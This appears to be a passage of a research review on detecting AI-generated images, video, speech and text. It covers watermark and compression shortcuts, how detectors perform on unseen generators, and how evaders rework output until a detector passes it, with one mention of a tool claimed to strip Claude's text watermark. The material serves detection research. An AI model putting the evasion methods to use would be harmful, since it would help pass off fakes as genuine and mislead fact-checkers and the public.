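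These losses are much smaller than those for speech. Some of the Pika and Open-Sora 2 videos had weak marks or none, so the detectors could not rely on marks alone. This fits the explanation for the commercial speech detector. The study did not cover invisible video watermarks.

For images, the two studies that Müller and Debus cite looked at watermarks added after training. Wu, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Watermarks Bugs for Deepfake Detectors?*, ran existing detectors on faces with and without three invisible watermarks. One detector, Xception, caught 20.8% of the fakes without a watermark and between 10.9% and 17.5% with one. It accepted over 98% of genuine faces either way. The watermarks made fakes look more genuine to the detector, which is the opposite of the shortcut. Wu and colleagues suggest that the watermarks overlap with the forgery traces that detectors look for. Yu,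 Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust deepfake detector against deep image watermarking*, also report that watermarks make existing detectors less accurate.

If adding a watermark to genuine files raises their scores, the detector has probably learned to treat the watermark as a sign of synthesis. If adding one to fakes lowers their scores, the watermark is probably hiding other traces of synthesis.

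*Beyond Generation* (2026) tests how SynthID affects multimodal language models' judgments of whether face images are AI-generated. When Gemini's visible logo was absent, the SynthID watermark made a statistically significant difference to the scores. But Gemini still recognised all of its own images as AI-generated when they had neither mark. None of these image studies trained a detector on fakes that all carried an invisible watermark, so the case for a SynthID shortcut depends on the speech experiments. Google could settle the question because it can produce the same images with and without the watermark.

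### File format, size and source

Any difference in how a builder collected the two classes can act the same way. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examined GenImage, a large collection for training image detectors. Its genuine photographs come in many sizes and are stored in JPEG, a format that discards some detail to save space. Its generated images are uncompressed PNG files in four sizes.

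Compressing the generated images made detectors miss far more of them. Because compression might have destroyed real traces of synthesis, Grommelt and colleagues took uncompressed genuine photographs of faces, which have no such traces, and compressed them. A detector trained on images from Midjourney correctly accepted 80% of the photographs before compression, 95% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression. It had partly learned to treat JPEG artefacts as a sign of a real photograph. Detectors also did worse on genuine photographs whose size was close to that of the generated images in their training set.

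The type of mark affects which files a builder collects. Content Credentials seldom survive an upload to social media, so a builder who finds fakes by looking for them will mostly get files that no platform has recompressed. If the genuine examples come from social networks, compression will separate real from fake almost perfectly in the training data. The detector may then accept as genuine any fakes that have passed through a platform, which are also the most likely to have lost their marks.

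*Where the Real Clips Came From* (Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence from video. Video files save space by storing some frames whole and others as changes from neighbouring frames. Counting the frames of each type, without using the images themselves, separated genuine from generated clips in four public benchmarks with an AUROC between 0.84 and 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing. After re-encoding every clip in the same way and matching their lengths, the AUROC was still 0.61 to 0.63 on three of the four.

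Cakiroglu and colleagues also set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the genuine clips in its own benchmark, then tested it on other collections of genuine video. Every detector in this test flagged at least 15% of the clips in at least one other collection. One flagged every clip in a collection that the distributor had reduced to three frames per second. Resetting the threshold on genuine videos from the new collection brought false alarms back to about 5%, but one detector's recall then fell from 39% to 22%. Another detector, built on WaveRep, kept its recall above 90% across two benchmarks, though having trained on two of the five generators in one of them may have helped.

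A detector could also use subject matter as a shortcut. Cakiroglu and colleagues could tell any two of six genuine video collections apart by the general appearance of the frames, with an AUROC of at least 0.75. Genuine news photographs show many politicians, but marked fakes may show few, because several of the companies most likely to add marks refuse requests for political deepfakes. A detector trained on both could learn that a picture of a politician is probably real, although nobody seems to have tested this.

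### Making the two classes alike

The remedy is to make the misleading feature equally common in both classes. Müller and Debus retrained AASIST on the original ASVspoof 2019 clips plus a copy of every clip, genuine and synthetic, with the PerTh watermark added. Half of each class then had the watermark, so it no longer predicted the label.

| Test clips, none watermarked | Control | Trained on watermarked fakes | Watermark on half of both classes |
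|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 13.8% | 31.2% | 14.4% |
| ASVspoof 2021 | 14.3% | 23.0% | 14.6% |
| In-the-Wild | 18.7% | 27.4% | 17.4% |

The retrained detector did about as well as the control on all three collections. Adding the watermark to genuine speech now changed its false positive rate by less than one percentage point.

Wang, Liu and Sun got a smaller gain for video by adding some generated videos without marks and some genuine ones with marks to the training set. Their best detector's recall on unmarked fakes rose from 69.3% to 73.1%, still below the 78.4% it had reached on marked ones. The added videos only weakened the link between mark and label, while Müller and Debus removed it.

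Equalising file format and size also improves detection across generators. Grommelt and colleagues retrained two kinds of detector on images with the same compression and similar sizes. Average accuracy across generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one and from 74.1% to 85.8% for the other, even though the new training sets were less than a quarter as large. But accuracy fell by about 7 points when a detector trained on Stable Diffusion images was tested on images from Wukong, a generator whose output is the same size, because the shared size had inflated the earlier result. A shared watermark could inflate accuracy in the same way.

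The complete remedy is difficult for builders who have only marked fakes. Müller and Debus had every synthetic clip both with and without the watermark, but someone who collects marked files from circulation has only the marked version. If that person added the watermark to half of the genuine files, every unmarked training file would be genuine, and the detector could learn to classify any unmarked file as genuine. Adding it to all of them would remove the cue, but the detector would never have trained on an unmarked file. Both options also require the program that adds the watermark. If a company keeps that program private to prevent forgery, only that company can use it. The company can also generate unmarked copies of its own fakes, so it can apply the complete remedy.

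A remedy for one watermark may not work for another. Zhang and colleagues added a mixture of watermarks to half of their training clips in both classes. The detector had an EER of 15.7% on In-the-Wild when three quarters of the clips carried unfamiliar watermarks, compared with 13.4% for one trained without watermarks. Even with familiar watermarks, the results were better on some collections and worse on others.

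Removing one shortcut can also strengthen another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) used photographs of birds in which both the background and a visible stock-photo watermark were clues to the correct label. Training that neutralised the watermark lowered accuracy on the background shortcut from 91.9% to 86.2%. Equalising watermarks might therefore make a detector depend more on compression or image size. Some builders try to remove many such differences at once by training on content-matched pairs of genuine and generated images.

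Even a perfect remedy would only make a detector perform as well as it would have without the watermark. Müller and Debus's retrained detector still had an EER of 17.4% on In-the-Wild, close to the control's 18.7%. Watermarking both classes removes a false cue, but it doesn't add examples from generators missing from the training set.

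## How well do detectors do on generators they were not trained on?

In 2024 OpenAI described a classifier for images from its own generator, DALL·E 3. It flagged about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and under 0.5% of images made without AI, but only 5–10% of images from other generators. The last figure is low by design, because OpenAI built the classifier to establish provenance, and a perfect one would flag no other company's images.

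At these rates, if half the unmarked images in a pool were DALL·E 3 pictures that had lost their metadata and half came from other generators, the classifier would catch 51–54% of them. If all of them came from other generators, it would catch 5–10%.

OpenAI now relies on marks to identify its own pictures, and announced on 19 May 2026 that they carry SynthID. This is a step back for unmarked media, because OpenAI's mark reader, Verify, cannot recognise an OpenAI picture that never had a mark, while a classifier might.

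### GPT-Image-2 in its first week

A large company's new model provides a natural test of older detectors. OpenAI launched GPT-Image-2 on 21 April 2026, and Ali collected 2,000 of its images from posts on X over the next week.

OpenAI's tool for reading its watermark found it in 18% of a sample of 200 pictures. None of the 145 posted before 25 April had the watermark, but 13 of the 18 posted that day did, so OpenAI switched it on almost a month before announcing it. Most of the pictures had neither the watermark nor metadata, which makes the sample close to the media that detectors are needed for.

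The table shows how three freely available detectors did on all 2,000 pictures and on 2,000 old Flickr photographs. None of the three was trained on GPT-Image-2 images.

| Detector | Training data | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned SigLIP2 | 120,000 images | 85.0% | 16.8% |
| SigLIP2 and DINOv2 combined | about 95,000 images | 79.1% | 5.5% |
| Community Forensics | 2.7 million images, 4,803 generators | 7.5% | 0.05% |
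| At least two of the three agree | | 69.5% | 1.7% |

Two detectors caught about four in five images from a generator that did not exist when they were trained. The detector trained on the most generators caught the fewest, but only because its standard threshold was far too high for these images.

Requiring two detectors to agree removed most of the false alarms but reduced recall somewhat. In a pool where one image in ten is synthetic, 82% of the images flagged by two detectors would be synthetic, compared with 36% for the SigLIP2 detector alone. This works because the detectors make different mistakes. No two detectors had a correlation above 0.35 in which fakes they caught.

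Ali also sent 200 fakes and 200 photographs to Hive Moderation's commercial detector, which caught 84% of the fakes and flagged none of the photographs. Those photographs seem to have been harder than average, since the combined SigLIP2 and DINOv2 detector flagged 11% of them, twice its rate on the full set. But Hive's result does not count as a held-out test, because its training data probably included images from GPT-Image-2, which the tool could name as a generator.

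The false positive rates may not hold for pictures taken on a current phone, since the Flickr photographs come from old cameras.

### How the earlier tests came out

Optimism about detecting images from held-out generators goes back to a 2020 paper by Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues, *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*. They trained an ordinary image classifier on the output of a single generator, ProGAN, and it recognised images from many other generators of the time. It did not generalise as well to the diffusion models that came later.

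The standard test for the diffusion era is GenImage, a 2023 collection of images from eight generators. Researchers usually train on its Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and test on all eight. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) retrained the 2020 design this way and compared it with a much simpler detector built on DINOv3, a large image model trained on 1.7 billion unlabeled web images. They kept DINOv3 unchanged and trained only one linear layer on top of it, which scores each image using a weighted sum of DINOv3's features. The table shows balanced accuracy.

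| Images from | 2020 design | Linear layer on DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (used in training) | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Wukong | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| Midjourney | 61.0% | 93.4% |
| BigGAN | 53.0% | 99.1% |
| GLIDE | 52.2% | 96.3% |
| ADM | 50.7% | 84.9% |
| VQDM | 50.1% | 99.2% |

The 2020 design transferred almost perfectly to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of the training generator, but was hardly better than guessing on four of the others. The easiest unmarked sources to detect are therefore relatives of marked generators, such as a private fine-tune of a model that also runs in compliant apps. GenImage results somewhat overstate how easy these sources are to detect, because the benchmark's real and generated images also differ in file format and size, as Grommelt and colleagues found.

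The age of the training generator also mattered. In *Present and Future Generalization of Synthetic Image Detectors* (2024), each detector was trained on one generator, and had over 97% recall on that generator but did much worse on others. The detectors trained on the oldest models, Stable Diffusion 1 and the first two versions of Midjourney, had the lowest averages.

All these tests used images that researchers had generated themselves. For the Deepfake-Eval-2024 benchmark, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues instead collected fake images, video and audio that people had circulated during 2024. Open detectors' AUROC was 45–50% lower than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, though Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) note in *VendorBench-100* that their accuracy was still well below what vendors advertised.

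### What changed with newer image models

Much of the drop on circulating images has since disappeared, at least on the benchmarks from that period. Zhou and colleagues tested their detectors on four collections of images from social networks and online communities. The 2020 design averaged 57%, and it caught only 13% of the fakes in Chameleon, the one of the four made up of realistic pictures. A linear layer on the image model DINOv2 averaged 64%. A linear layer on its successor, DINOv3, averaged 94% with the same Stable Diffusion 1.4 training set.

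A better image model, with nothing added for forensics, therefore accounted for most of the difference. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the newer models' web training data included AI images. Links to Civitai and Liblib, two large sites for AI pictures, became much more common in web crawls from 2023 onwards. Models trained on pictures and captions together may also learn the words people attach to such pictures. For three of the recent ones, the label that best matched the fakes in Chameleon was "AI generated", while for CLIP, an early model, it was "modern design".

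To test the idea, the team compared the web version of DINOv3 with one of the same design trained only on satellite photographs. The web version detected 90% of Chameleon's fakes, and the satellite version detected 12%. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the satellite version lacks much more than exposure to AI images.

If the explanation is right, many "held-out" generators are not fully held out. The linear layer was trained only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the image model beneath it had probably processed output from dozens of generators, marked and unmarked. This helps people who build detectors, because the web has already supplied examples that no mark reader could label. It is a problem for the tests, though, because Chameleon's fakes come from ArtStation, Civitai and Liblib, and the image model may have learned from some of the same pictures.

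Generators released after the crawl are a cleaner test. On AIGI-Now, a benchmark of nine recent generators including GPT-4o and Nano Banana, the DINOv3 detector averaged 86% and the best of the simple detectors averaged 91%. These scores are lower than on the older collections but far above the 53–70% that specialised detectors scored in the same comparison.

### One training generator and a 97% average

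*Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach with a detector called PE-SMP. The detector uses a frozen Perception Encoder, another large image model, to turn each picture into a long list of numbers, which the researchers treated as a direction in space. They compared AI images with photographs of the same kind of object for 1,000 kinds, such as a particular breed of dog. In every kind, the average direction of the AI images differed from that of the photographs, and part of the difference was the same for all kinds.

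PE-SMP builds on that pattern in four steps:

1. It sorts 4,096 training images into 16 groups with similar content.
2. For each group, it learns two reference directions, one for genuine images and one for generated ones. The gap between them combines a shift common to all groups with an adjustment for that group.
3. For a new image, it calculates in each group the angle to the genuine reference minus the angle to the generated one.
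4. It averages these differences, giving more weight to the groups that the image resembles, and flags the image if the result is zero or above.

Trained only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, PE-SMP averaged 97.2% balanced accuracy over seven benchmarks, including GenImage, Chameleon and AIGI-Now, and scored at least 95.0% on each. On the four collections from social networks and online communities, most of the other detectors scored between 46% and 75%.

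The exact figure depends on settings that a builder with only marked fakes could not have chosen so well. Guo and colleagues varied the number of groups and tested each version on Chameleon, one of the seven benchmarks. Accuracy was 64% with four groups, 96% with sixteen and 74% with sixty-four. They also varied the limit on how far the detector may adjust an image's direction, and accuracy was 88% at 20 degrees, 96% at 30 and 85% at 45. PE-SMP uses the best setting from each comparison. The team also read the image's features from the encoder's 50th layer, which had the highest average across the seven benchmarks among the layers they tried.

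In all of these versions the detector still ranked fakes above photographs almost perfectly, and the swings came from the threshold. With sixty-four groups, for example, PE-SMP flagged over half of Chameleon's real photographs. Ali found the same fault in Community Forensics, but in the opposite direction. A builder can correct it only with labeled examples from the setting where the detector will be used.

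The broader result is more robust. When the team removed or simplified parts of the scoring method one at a time, the average stayed between 93% and 95%, and a plain linear layer on the same features still reached 88%. The choice of layer mattered more, as the average fell to 81% when the team used the encoder's standard output instead of the 50th layer's features. So one generator's output can be enough to train a detector that works on many others, if the underlying image model is good and the test images resemble those in the seven benchmarks.

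### Fakes that fact-checkers investigated

For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used automated searches of news sites, fact-checking organisations and social media posts to find AI images that people had used to support claims about public events, along with some openly disclosed ones, such as fashion advertisements. Human reviewers accepted an image only if they had evidence about that particular picture, such as its creator's admission or the original photograph behind an edit. They did not use detectors to select images. The collection has 600 images that AI had generated or edited and 638 genuine photographs of related subjects, mostly from news organisations.

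The test covered 24 systems: ten forensic detectors that work on the image alone, six multimodal language models adapted for forensics, and eight general-purpose ones. For 222 of the 600 AI images (37%), at least 18 of the 24 systems labeled the image real. Eight images fooled all 24.

The table compares some of the systems' results with their results on other benchmarks. The first column of figures is the average over eight earlier benchmarks. The team did not run the general-purpose models on those eight.

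| System | Balanced accuracy, earlier benchmarks | Balanced accuracy, WildAIGC-Bench | Recall, WildAIGC-Bench | False positive rate, WildAIGC-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, fine-tuned (PE-518) | 95.0% | 60.6% | 22.8% | 1.7% |
| OmniAID | 91.0% | 62.5% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| B-Free | 86.9% | 66.6% | 36.3% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 69.4% | 40.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 79.2% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

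PE-518 is the most useful comparison with PE-SMP. The team built it from a smaller version of the same Perception Encoder and trained it on three large collections instead of one generator's output. On earlier benchmarks it scored about as well as PE-SMP, with 99.4% on WildRF, whose training images it had used, and 90.9% on Chameleon. On WildAIGC-Bench, its recall fell from an average of 93% to 23%.

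A better threshold would not fix PE-518's performance on these images. Its AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, fell from 98.6% to 56.6%, close to guessing. Ali's and Guo's detectors, by contrast, had useful scores but badly placed thresholds.

The difference in recall has a large effect on the share of fakes caught, c + (1 − c) × r. With c at 18%, a mark reader and a detector with 93% recall on unmarked media would together catch 94% of fakes. If the detector had PE-518's recall here instead, they would catch 37%.

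The general-purpose language models did best, partly by using evidence other than traces of synthesis. Kimi K3 judged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire to be fake partly because the sign had survived the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Some models also used clues in the surrounding post. When the team cropped 126 of the images to remove captions and interface elements, average recall on those images fell by 13 points for the general-purpose models and rose by 5 for the forensic detectors. The drop was 45 points on the 12 posts where cropping removed both a visible sign of AI generation and text describing the claim. The figures in the table come from the cropped images. Even with cropping, a model may recognize a famous fake from fact-checks in its training data, which would not help it with a fake that nobody has investigated yet.

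### Why one test gives 97% and another 61%

Nobody has published a test of PE-SMP on WildAIGC-Bench. Its frozen encoder might hold up better than PE-518's fine-tuned one, since Zhou and colleagues found that even light fine-tuning on Stable Diffusion 1.4 made such encoders worse at recognising fakes from other sources. But all ten forensic detectors, including OmniAID, which uses DINOv3, did worse on WildAIGC-Bench than their averages on earlier benchmarks, so PE-SMP's performance would probably drop sharply. The two results differ mostly because the test images differ.

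How the researchers found the fakes probably matters most. The fakes in Chameleon come from sites where people display AI art, and those in SocialRF, another of the seven benchmarks, come from AI-art hashtags, so the people who made them had no reason to hide their origin. Half of the test images in AIGI-Now come from surreal prompts, and PE-SMP did better on those than on the ordinary ones. WildAIGC-Bench excludes obviously stylised art and concentrates on pictures that someone took, or might have taken, for real. Fact-checkers have little reason to investigate plainly artificial pictures, so the benchmark is biased towards convincing fakes, and detectors' recall on it is probably lower than it would be on all unmarked images.

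The second difference is that the seven benchmarks behind PE-SMP's average consist almost entirely of wholly generated images, while WildAIGC-Bench includes photographs in which AI changed one part. In one of these photographs, an edit removed two parked vehicles so that a fire hazard appeared to have been cleared. WildAIGC-Bench pairs 20 edits with their originals, and a system gets a pair right only if it flags the edit and accepts the original. PE-518 got none of the 20 right and Gemini got eight. Zhou and colleagues found that their simple detectors were also weak on locally edited images, with recall between 45% and 62%. They suggest that averaging features over the whole image lets the genuine content outweigh the edited part.

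Processing images after generation also lowers recall, though less than this. In a direct test, Zhou and colleagues' DINOv3 detector caught 93% of the original AI images, 71% after transmission through social apps and 65% after recapture from a screen or print. Older detectors almost stopped working, and one called SAFE fell from 79% to under 1% after transmission. WildAIGC-Bench keeps screenshots and compressed copies, so processing must explain part of the gap, but it can't easily explain all of it, since 71% is still three times PE-518's recall.

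Newer generators are not always harder to detect. PE-SMP scored 96% on AIGI-Now, whose nine generators are all much newer than Stable Diffusion 1.4, and two of the detectors in Ali's study did well on a model that was a few days old. The losses on WildAIGC-Bench came from missed fakes, and five of the ten forensic detectors were more accurate on its genuine photographs than on those in earlier benchmarks. The choice of photographs matters more for PE-SMP, whose false alarm rate on Chameleon ranged from 2% to 73% depending on the number of groups.

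No test is a random sample of unmarked media, but two approximate different parts of it. Ali's pictures represent wholly generated images from a major company's newest model that are not yet marked or never marked. Two detectors with workable thresholds had about 80% recall on them. WildAIGC-Bench represents the fakes that people use as evidence, which often come from unknown generators and have been reposted several times. Forensic detectors had between 16% and 38% recall on it. However, fact-checkers identified some of its images by finding a SynthID watermark, so a mark reader would catch part of what the detectors miss.

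### Commercial detectors

Companies that sell detectors can keep adding examples from new generators, so their detectors may do better than free ones. The companies publish little about their training data, which makes it hard for outsiders to know whether a test generator was left out of it.

In 2026, Deshmukh and colleagues tested five commercial detectors on the same 100 images, which they had picked by hand to be difficult. The 79 fakes included face swaps, stills from video generators, digital presenters and small AI edits made on a phone. Of the 100 images, 78 were at most 256 pixels on the longer side.

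| Detector | Fakes caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 77 of 78 | 3 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | 66 of 79 | 2 of 21 |
| TruthScan | 28 of 79 | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | 24 of 79 | 0 of 21 |
| Sightengine | 20 of 79 | 0 of 21 |

Neural Defend gave no answer on one image. The last column is based on only 21 genuine pictures, too few to distinguish a false positive rate of 1% from one of 10%. In the other column, the gap between the top two detectors and the other three is too big to be chance, but those three are too close together to rank.

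Hive's results vary widely with the test. Ali cites two earlier evaluations in which it was 98% accurate on 630 artworks and 100% accurate on 200 images. Ali measured a recall of 84% on GPT-Image-2, and Deshmukh and colleagues measured 30%. Hive raised no false alarms in either of these two studies. The simplest explanation is that it recognises wholly generated pictures from generators it was trained on, but often misses face swaps, local edits and very small images.

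Thresholds again explain part of the low recall. Hive's AUROC on the 100 images was 90% and TruthScan's was 92%, so both ranked most fakes above most genuine pictures, but their thresholds were too high for these images. DRCT, a free detector, had the same problem, with an AUROC of 87% and a recall of 35%. A vendor may set a high threshold on purpose to limit false alarms, since wrongly accusing a photographer can do more harm than missing a fake. But a customer who reads only the AUROC would expect far better performance than the product delivers.

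### Video and speech

An image detector can be used on video by classifying each frame separately and combining the results. Zhou and colleagues report that their simple detectors, used this way, beat purpose-built video detectors on two benchmarks, VidProM and GenVideo, without any training on video. However, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* that many image detectors became much worse on videos from the generator OpenSora. Their own method, which compares small patches of an image with patches from genuine pictures instead of summarising the whole frame, still worked.

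They also showed how easily a detector can learn subject matter. When they trained one on genuine cats and generated dogs, its accuracy fell sharply on genuine dogs and generated cats. Similarly, if a video benchmark takes its genuine clips from one website and its fakes from another, a detector could learn to tell the websites apart. Cakiroglu and colleagues found differences in how genuine and fake clips were encoded in four public video benchmarks, so high scores on held-out video generators may partly reflect these differences.

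The watermark experiments on speech included a held-out test. Müller and Debus's control detector, trained without watermarks, had an equal error rate about five points higher on the In-the-Wild deepfakes than on the test set from its own collection. Speech detectors therefore lose accuracy on unfamiliar sources, but they don't fall to chance as the 2020 image design did on GLIDE or VQDM. Wider training more than halved the error on In-the-Wild in the study by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues.

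Errors in use would probably be higher, because an equal error rate assumes a threshold that builders cannot find without labeled clips from the new source. In-the-Wild is also several years old, and voice generators have improved a lot since. On the circulating audio in Deepfake-Eval-2024, open speech detectors lost about as much AUROC as the image and video detectors.

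## Can a detector keep up with people who try to avoid it?

Tests on held-out generators measure how well a detector handles output from generators it has not seen. Free detectors caught about four in five pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, but OpenAI was not trying to evade them when it launched the model. That result gives little idea of how often someone would succeed by reworking a picture until one of those detectors passes it.

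In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) drew this distinction for spam filters. Existing learning methods allowed for data that change over time, but not for changes made in response to the classifier, as happened with spam. Early filters worked well until spammers learned to disguise their messages, and each time engineers repaired a filter, spammers found new disguises.

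People who want to avoid detection of synthetic media can use a generator that adds no mark, or they can rework the output until it passes. Detectors that look for marks miss the output of an unmarked generator. For a forensic detector, that generator is like any other it wasn't trained on, so recall on held-out generators is a reasonable guide to how much of the output it will catch. Reworking defeats the forensic detector too, and its earlier recall figures are then a poor guide because the person posts only what the detector misses.

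### Who moves first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes classification as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, then Contestant studies it and may change an item, at a cost, before submitting it. Jury wants to classify each item according to what it was before the change. Contestant gets 1 if the classifier accepts the item and −1 if it rejects it, minus the cost of the change. Acceptance is therefore worth 2 more than rejection, so Contestant will change a rejected item whenever some acceptable version costs less than 2 to reach.

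Suppose a detector flags pictures that score 0.5 or more, and people who make fakes are willing to alter a picture enough to lower its score by up to 0.2. Any fake that scores below 0.7 can then get past the detector. A builder who expects this can lower the threshold to 0.3. Then only fakes that originally scored below 0.5 can get through, and the detector would have missed those at the old threshold even if nobody had altered them.

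How many false alarms this defence causes depends on whether the owners of genuine files adjust them. In Hardt and colleagues' example, a school uses the number of books in a household to predict a student's success. Any family can buy more books, so good students can meet a stricter standard too. But photographers seldom adjust their pictures to satisfy a detector, and in Dalvi and colleagues' version of the game only the malicious player can change anything, so every genuine photograph that scored between 0.3 and 0.5 would become a false alarm.

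The defence also works only if changing a fake takes substantial effort or makes it less useful. Dalvi and colleagues point out that a spammer will not alter an email so much that it no longer sells the product. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where removing a harmful link would make the spam pointless. Their classifier did better than a standard one even when spammers gamed it only a little and the assumptions about how hard changes were for them were partly wrong. But if a reworked fake is as good as the original and takes almost no effort to make, moving the threshold does not help. Ren and colleagues assume in their model of AI-written text that changes have no downside for the evader, who therefore succeeds whenever the text can cross to the accepted side of a fixed boundary.

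Keeping the detector secret is a weak defence. Hardt and colleagues note that details leak and that outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions. A public detector has to give decisions, and Ren and colleagues found that access to a detector's decisions was enough to defeat it. The EU's Code of Practice lets companies restrict the results of their forensic tools to verified experts. Restricting them makes the tools harder to practise against, but it also means that most people who want to check a file can't use them.

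A builder can also try to move second. According to *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), the side that runs the classifier can determine the order of play by how often it updates the classifier. When one side's gain is the other's loss, moving second is never worse than moving first. Suppose forgers have two disguises and the builder has two possible detectors, each of which catches a different disguise. The builder always loses if it has to choose a detector first, but always wins if it sees the disguise before choosing.

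Ordinary retraining is slow and starts only after new fakes appear. The builder has to find the fakes, label them and train on them, and people trying to avoid detection can then respond to the new version.

### Do marking rules push people towards unmarked tools?

A mark does not matter to someone who does not mind an AI label, but it removes much of a picture's value for someone who wants it to pass as real. That person has a reason to switch to an unmarked generator if it is good enough, cheap enough and easy to use. Marking rules would then drive the people whose output most needs detecting away from marked generators, while everyone else stayed.

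The overall label frequency c could fall only slightly even if many people who make deceptive pictures switch to unmarked tools. Suppose the users of a popular generator make 1,000 pictures, all marked, and 100 of them are meant to deceive. If the makers of 60 of those 100 switch to an unmarked tool, c falls from 100% to 94% overall, but to 40% among the deceptive pictures.

The evidence that people switch to noncompliant generators is circumstantial. The popularity of a tool that claimed to remove Claude's text watermark and the low labeling rate for deepfakes on sensitive subjects both fit the idea but have other explanations. There is also some evidence against it. Fact-checkers found a SynthID watermark in some of the fakes in WildAIGC-Bench, so the people who made those used a compliant generator.

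A direct test would compare the generators behind deceptive posts before and after a marking rule took effect, for instance around August 2026 in the EU. Researchers would have to identify the generator behind each unmarked post and separate the effect of the rule from the effect of better open models arriving.

### Labeling genuine items instead of fakes

Ren and colleagues propose test-time adaptation, a faster way for detectors of AI-written text to respond to evasion. The detector keeps adjusting to the unlabeled text that people submit. It uses positive-unlabeled learning with the usual roles reversed, so genuine text is the labeled class and the submissions are the unlabeled pool. Training therefore needs no labeled AI-written text.

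The detector must accept all the labeled genuine items and, subject to that, accept as little of the pool as possible. Suppose a service receives a pool of 1,000 texts, of which 700 are genuine, 200 are ordinary AI text and 100 are AI text that someone reworked to pass last month's detector. Last month's detector accepts the 700 and the 100, or 80% of the pool. A detector that also rejects the reworked texts accepts 70%, so it is better under this rule. Any detector that accepts less than 70% must reject some of the genuine texts. If the labeled texts are typical of those 700, it would reject some labeled texts too, which the rule forbids.

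The general proof follows the same steps. For a detector f, write H(f), A(f) and B(f) for the shares of genuine, ordinary AI and reworked AI items that it accepts, and h, a and b for each group's share of the pool. The detector accepts this share of the pool:

h × H(f) + a × A(f) + b × B(f).

The labeled genuine items force H(f) to be 1, so the total is at least h, and it equals h only if A(f) and B(f) are both zero. Therefore, if any available detector can separate the classes, the detector with the lowest total rejects every fake, including those designed to fool an earlier detector.

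The proof assumes nothing about how fakes are labeled, because no fakes are labeled. So it doesn't matter which generators add marks or whether marked fakes resemble unmarked ones. However, the SCAR assumption now applies to the genuine items, so the labeled ones must be a fair sample of the genuine items in the pool. Ren and colleagues apply the rule with the (TED)^n algorithm.

The method fails if fakes become indistinguishable from genuine items, because the total variation bound still applies. It also fails if the genuine items in the pool change while the labeled ones stay the same.

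Third, because real pools are finite, the pool must contain many reworked fakes that share a pattern missing from the labeled texts. A flexible network can reject any single item by learning its peculiarities, and rejecting a genuine item reduces the accepted share as much as rejecting a fake. Training therefore does little to favor rejecting a lone reworked fake over a genuine item, whereas one simple boundary removes a hundred fakes that share such a pattern.

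Ren and colleagues expect such shared habits because many people use the same few tools. They cite two professors who asked students to admit to unauthorised AI use and noticed the phrase "sincerely apologize" in an unusual number of the replies, a pattern that no single reply would have revealed.

### Results on text written to avoid detection

Ren and colleagues tested the method on scientific abstracts and versions rewritten by language models, using 11 models across their experiments. They split the abstracts into sentences and fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to tell human sentences from AI ones. They trained one version on labeled examples of both classes and the other with the reversed method. They also tested Pangram, a commercial detector, on whole abstracts, because its maker doesn't claim it is reliable on text as short as a single sentence.

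Pangram caught 96.0% of the ordinary AI abstracts but only 27.0% of those written to evade it. It flagged no human abstracts in either test. The adapting detector caught 93.3% of the evasive abstracts after training on unlabeled samples of them.

The evasive text lost little quality. Ren and colleagues had GPT 5.5 compare 100 abstracts with their rewrites, and it found that the evasive versions generally kept the content. Missing or invented content did not explain which texts got past the detector.

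The team then ran the game for three rounds. In each round, the evading side produced new text to evade the latest detector, and the ordinary detector received labeled examples of that text only afterwards. The table shows the last round's results.

| Last round | AI sentences caught | Human sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector, retrained on earlier rounds | 49.2% | about 11% |
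| Adapting detector | 99% | about 10% |

Retraining made evasion harder. The evading side needed 10 attempts to defeat Pangram, 15 to defeat the ordinary detector in the second round and 35 in the last. But 35 attempts is not many for someone with a strong reason to succeed.

The experiment may have been easier for the adapting detector than real use would be. The evading side worked against a frozen copy of the detector's previous version, and the detector then trained on samples of the result, so the detector always adapted last. Without those samples, the evading side could defeat the reversed method too. Ren and colleagues think a detector that kept changing during the attack would be harder to defeat, but they did not test one. They also warn that people might deliberately corrupt the pool, since the detector's users supply it.

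AI text also made up 75% of the pool's sentences, which is probably far more than in most real collections. The team also tried other mixes, with 5,000 human sentences and from none to 15,000 sentences of each kind of AI text. Small amounts of evasive text were enough to beat the ordinary detector by a wide margin, even in pools that were mostly human. For these mixes, however, the team reported only how much AI text the detector caught, not how much human text it wrongly flagged.

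False alarms matter more when most of the sentences are human-written. If one sentence in ten were AI-written and the error rates stayed the same, nearly half of the sentences the adapting detector flagged would be human-written. Longer texts should reduce the problem, because a single sentence gives a detector little evidence.

A service may need to adapt before it can collect a large pool of text. Ren and colleagues also tried an older method, test-time training, in which the network learns both to classify text and to fill in hidden words. Filling in words needs no labels, so incoming text can keep updating the part of the network that both tasks share. This method also adapted to the evasive text, using batches of 64 sentences or as few as two abstracts.

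### New models and changing human writing

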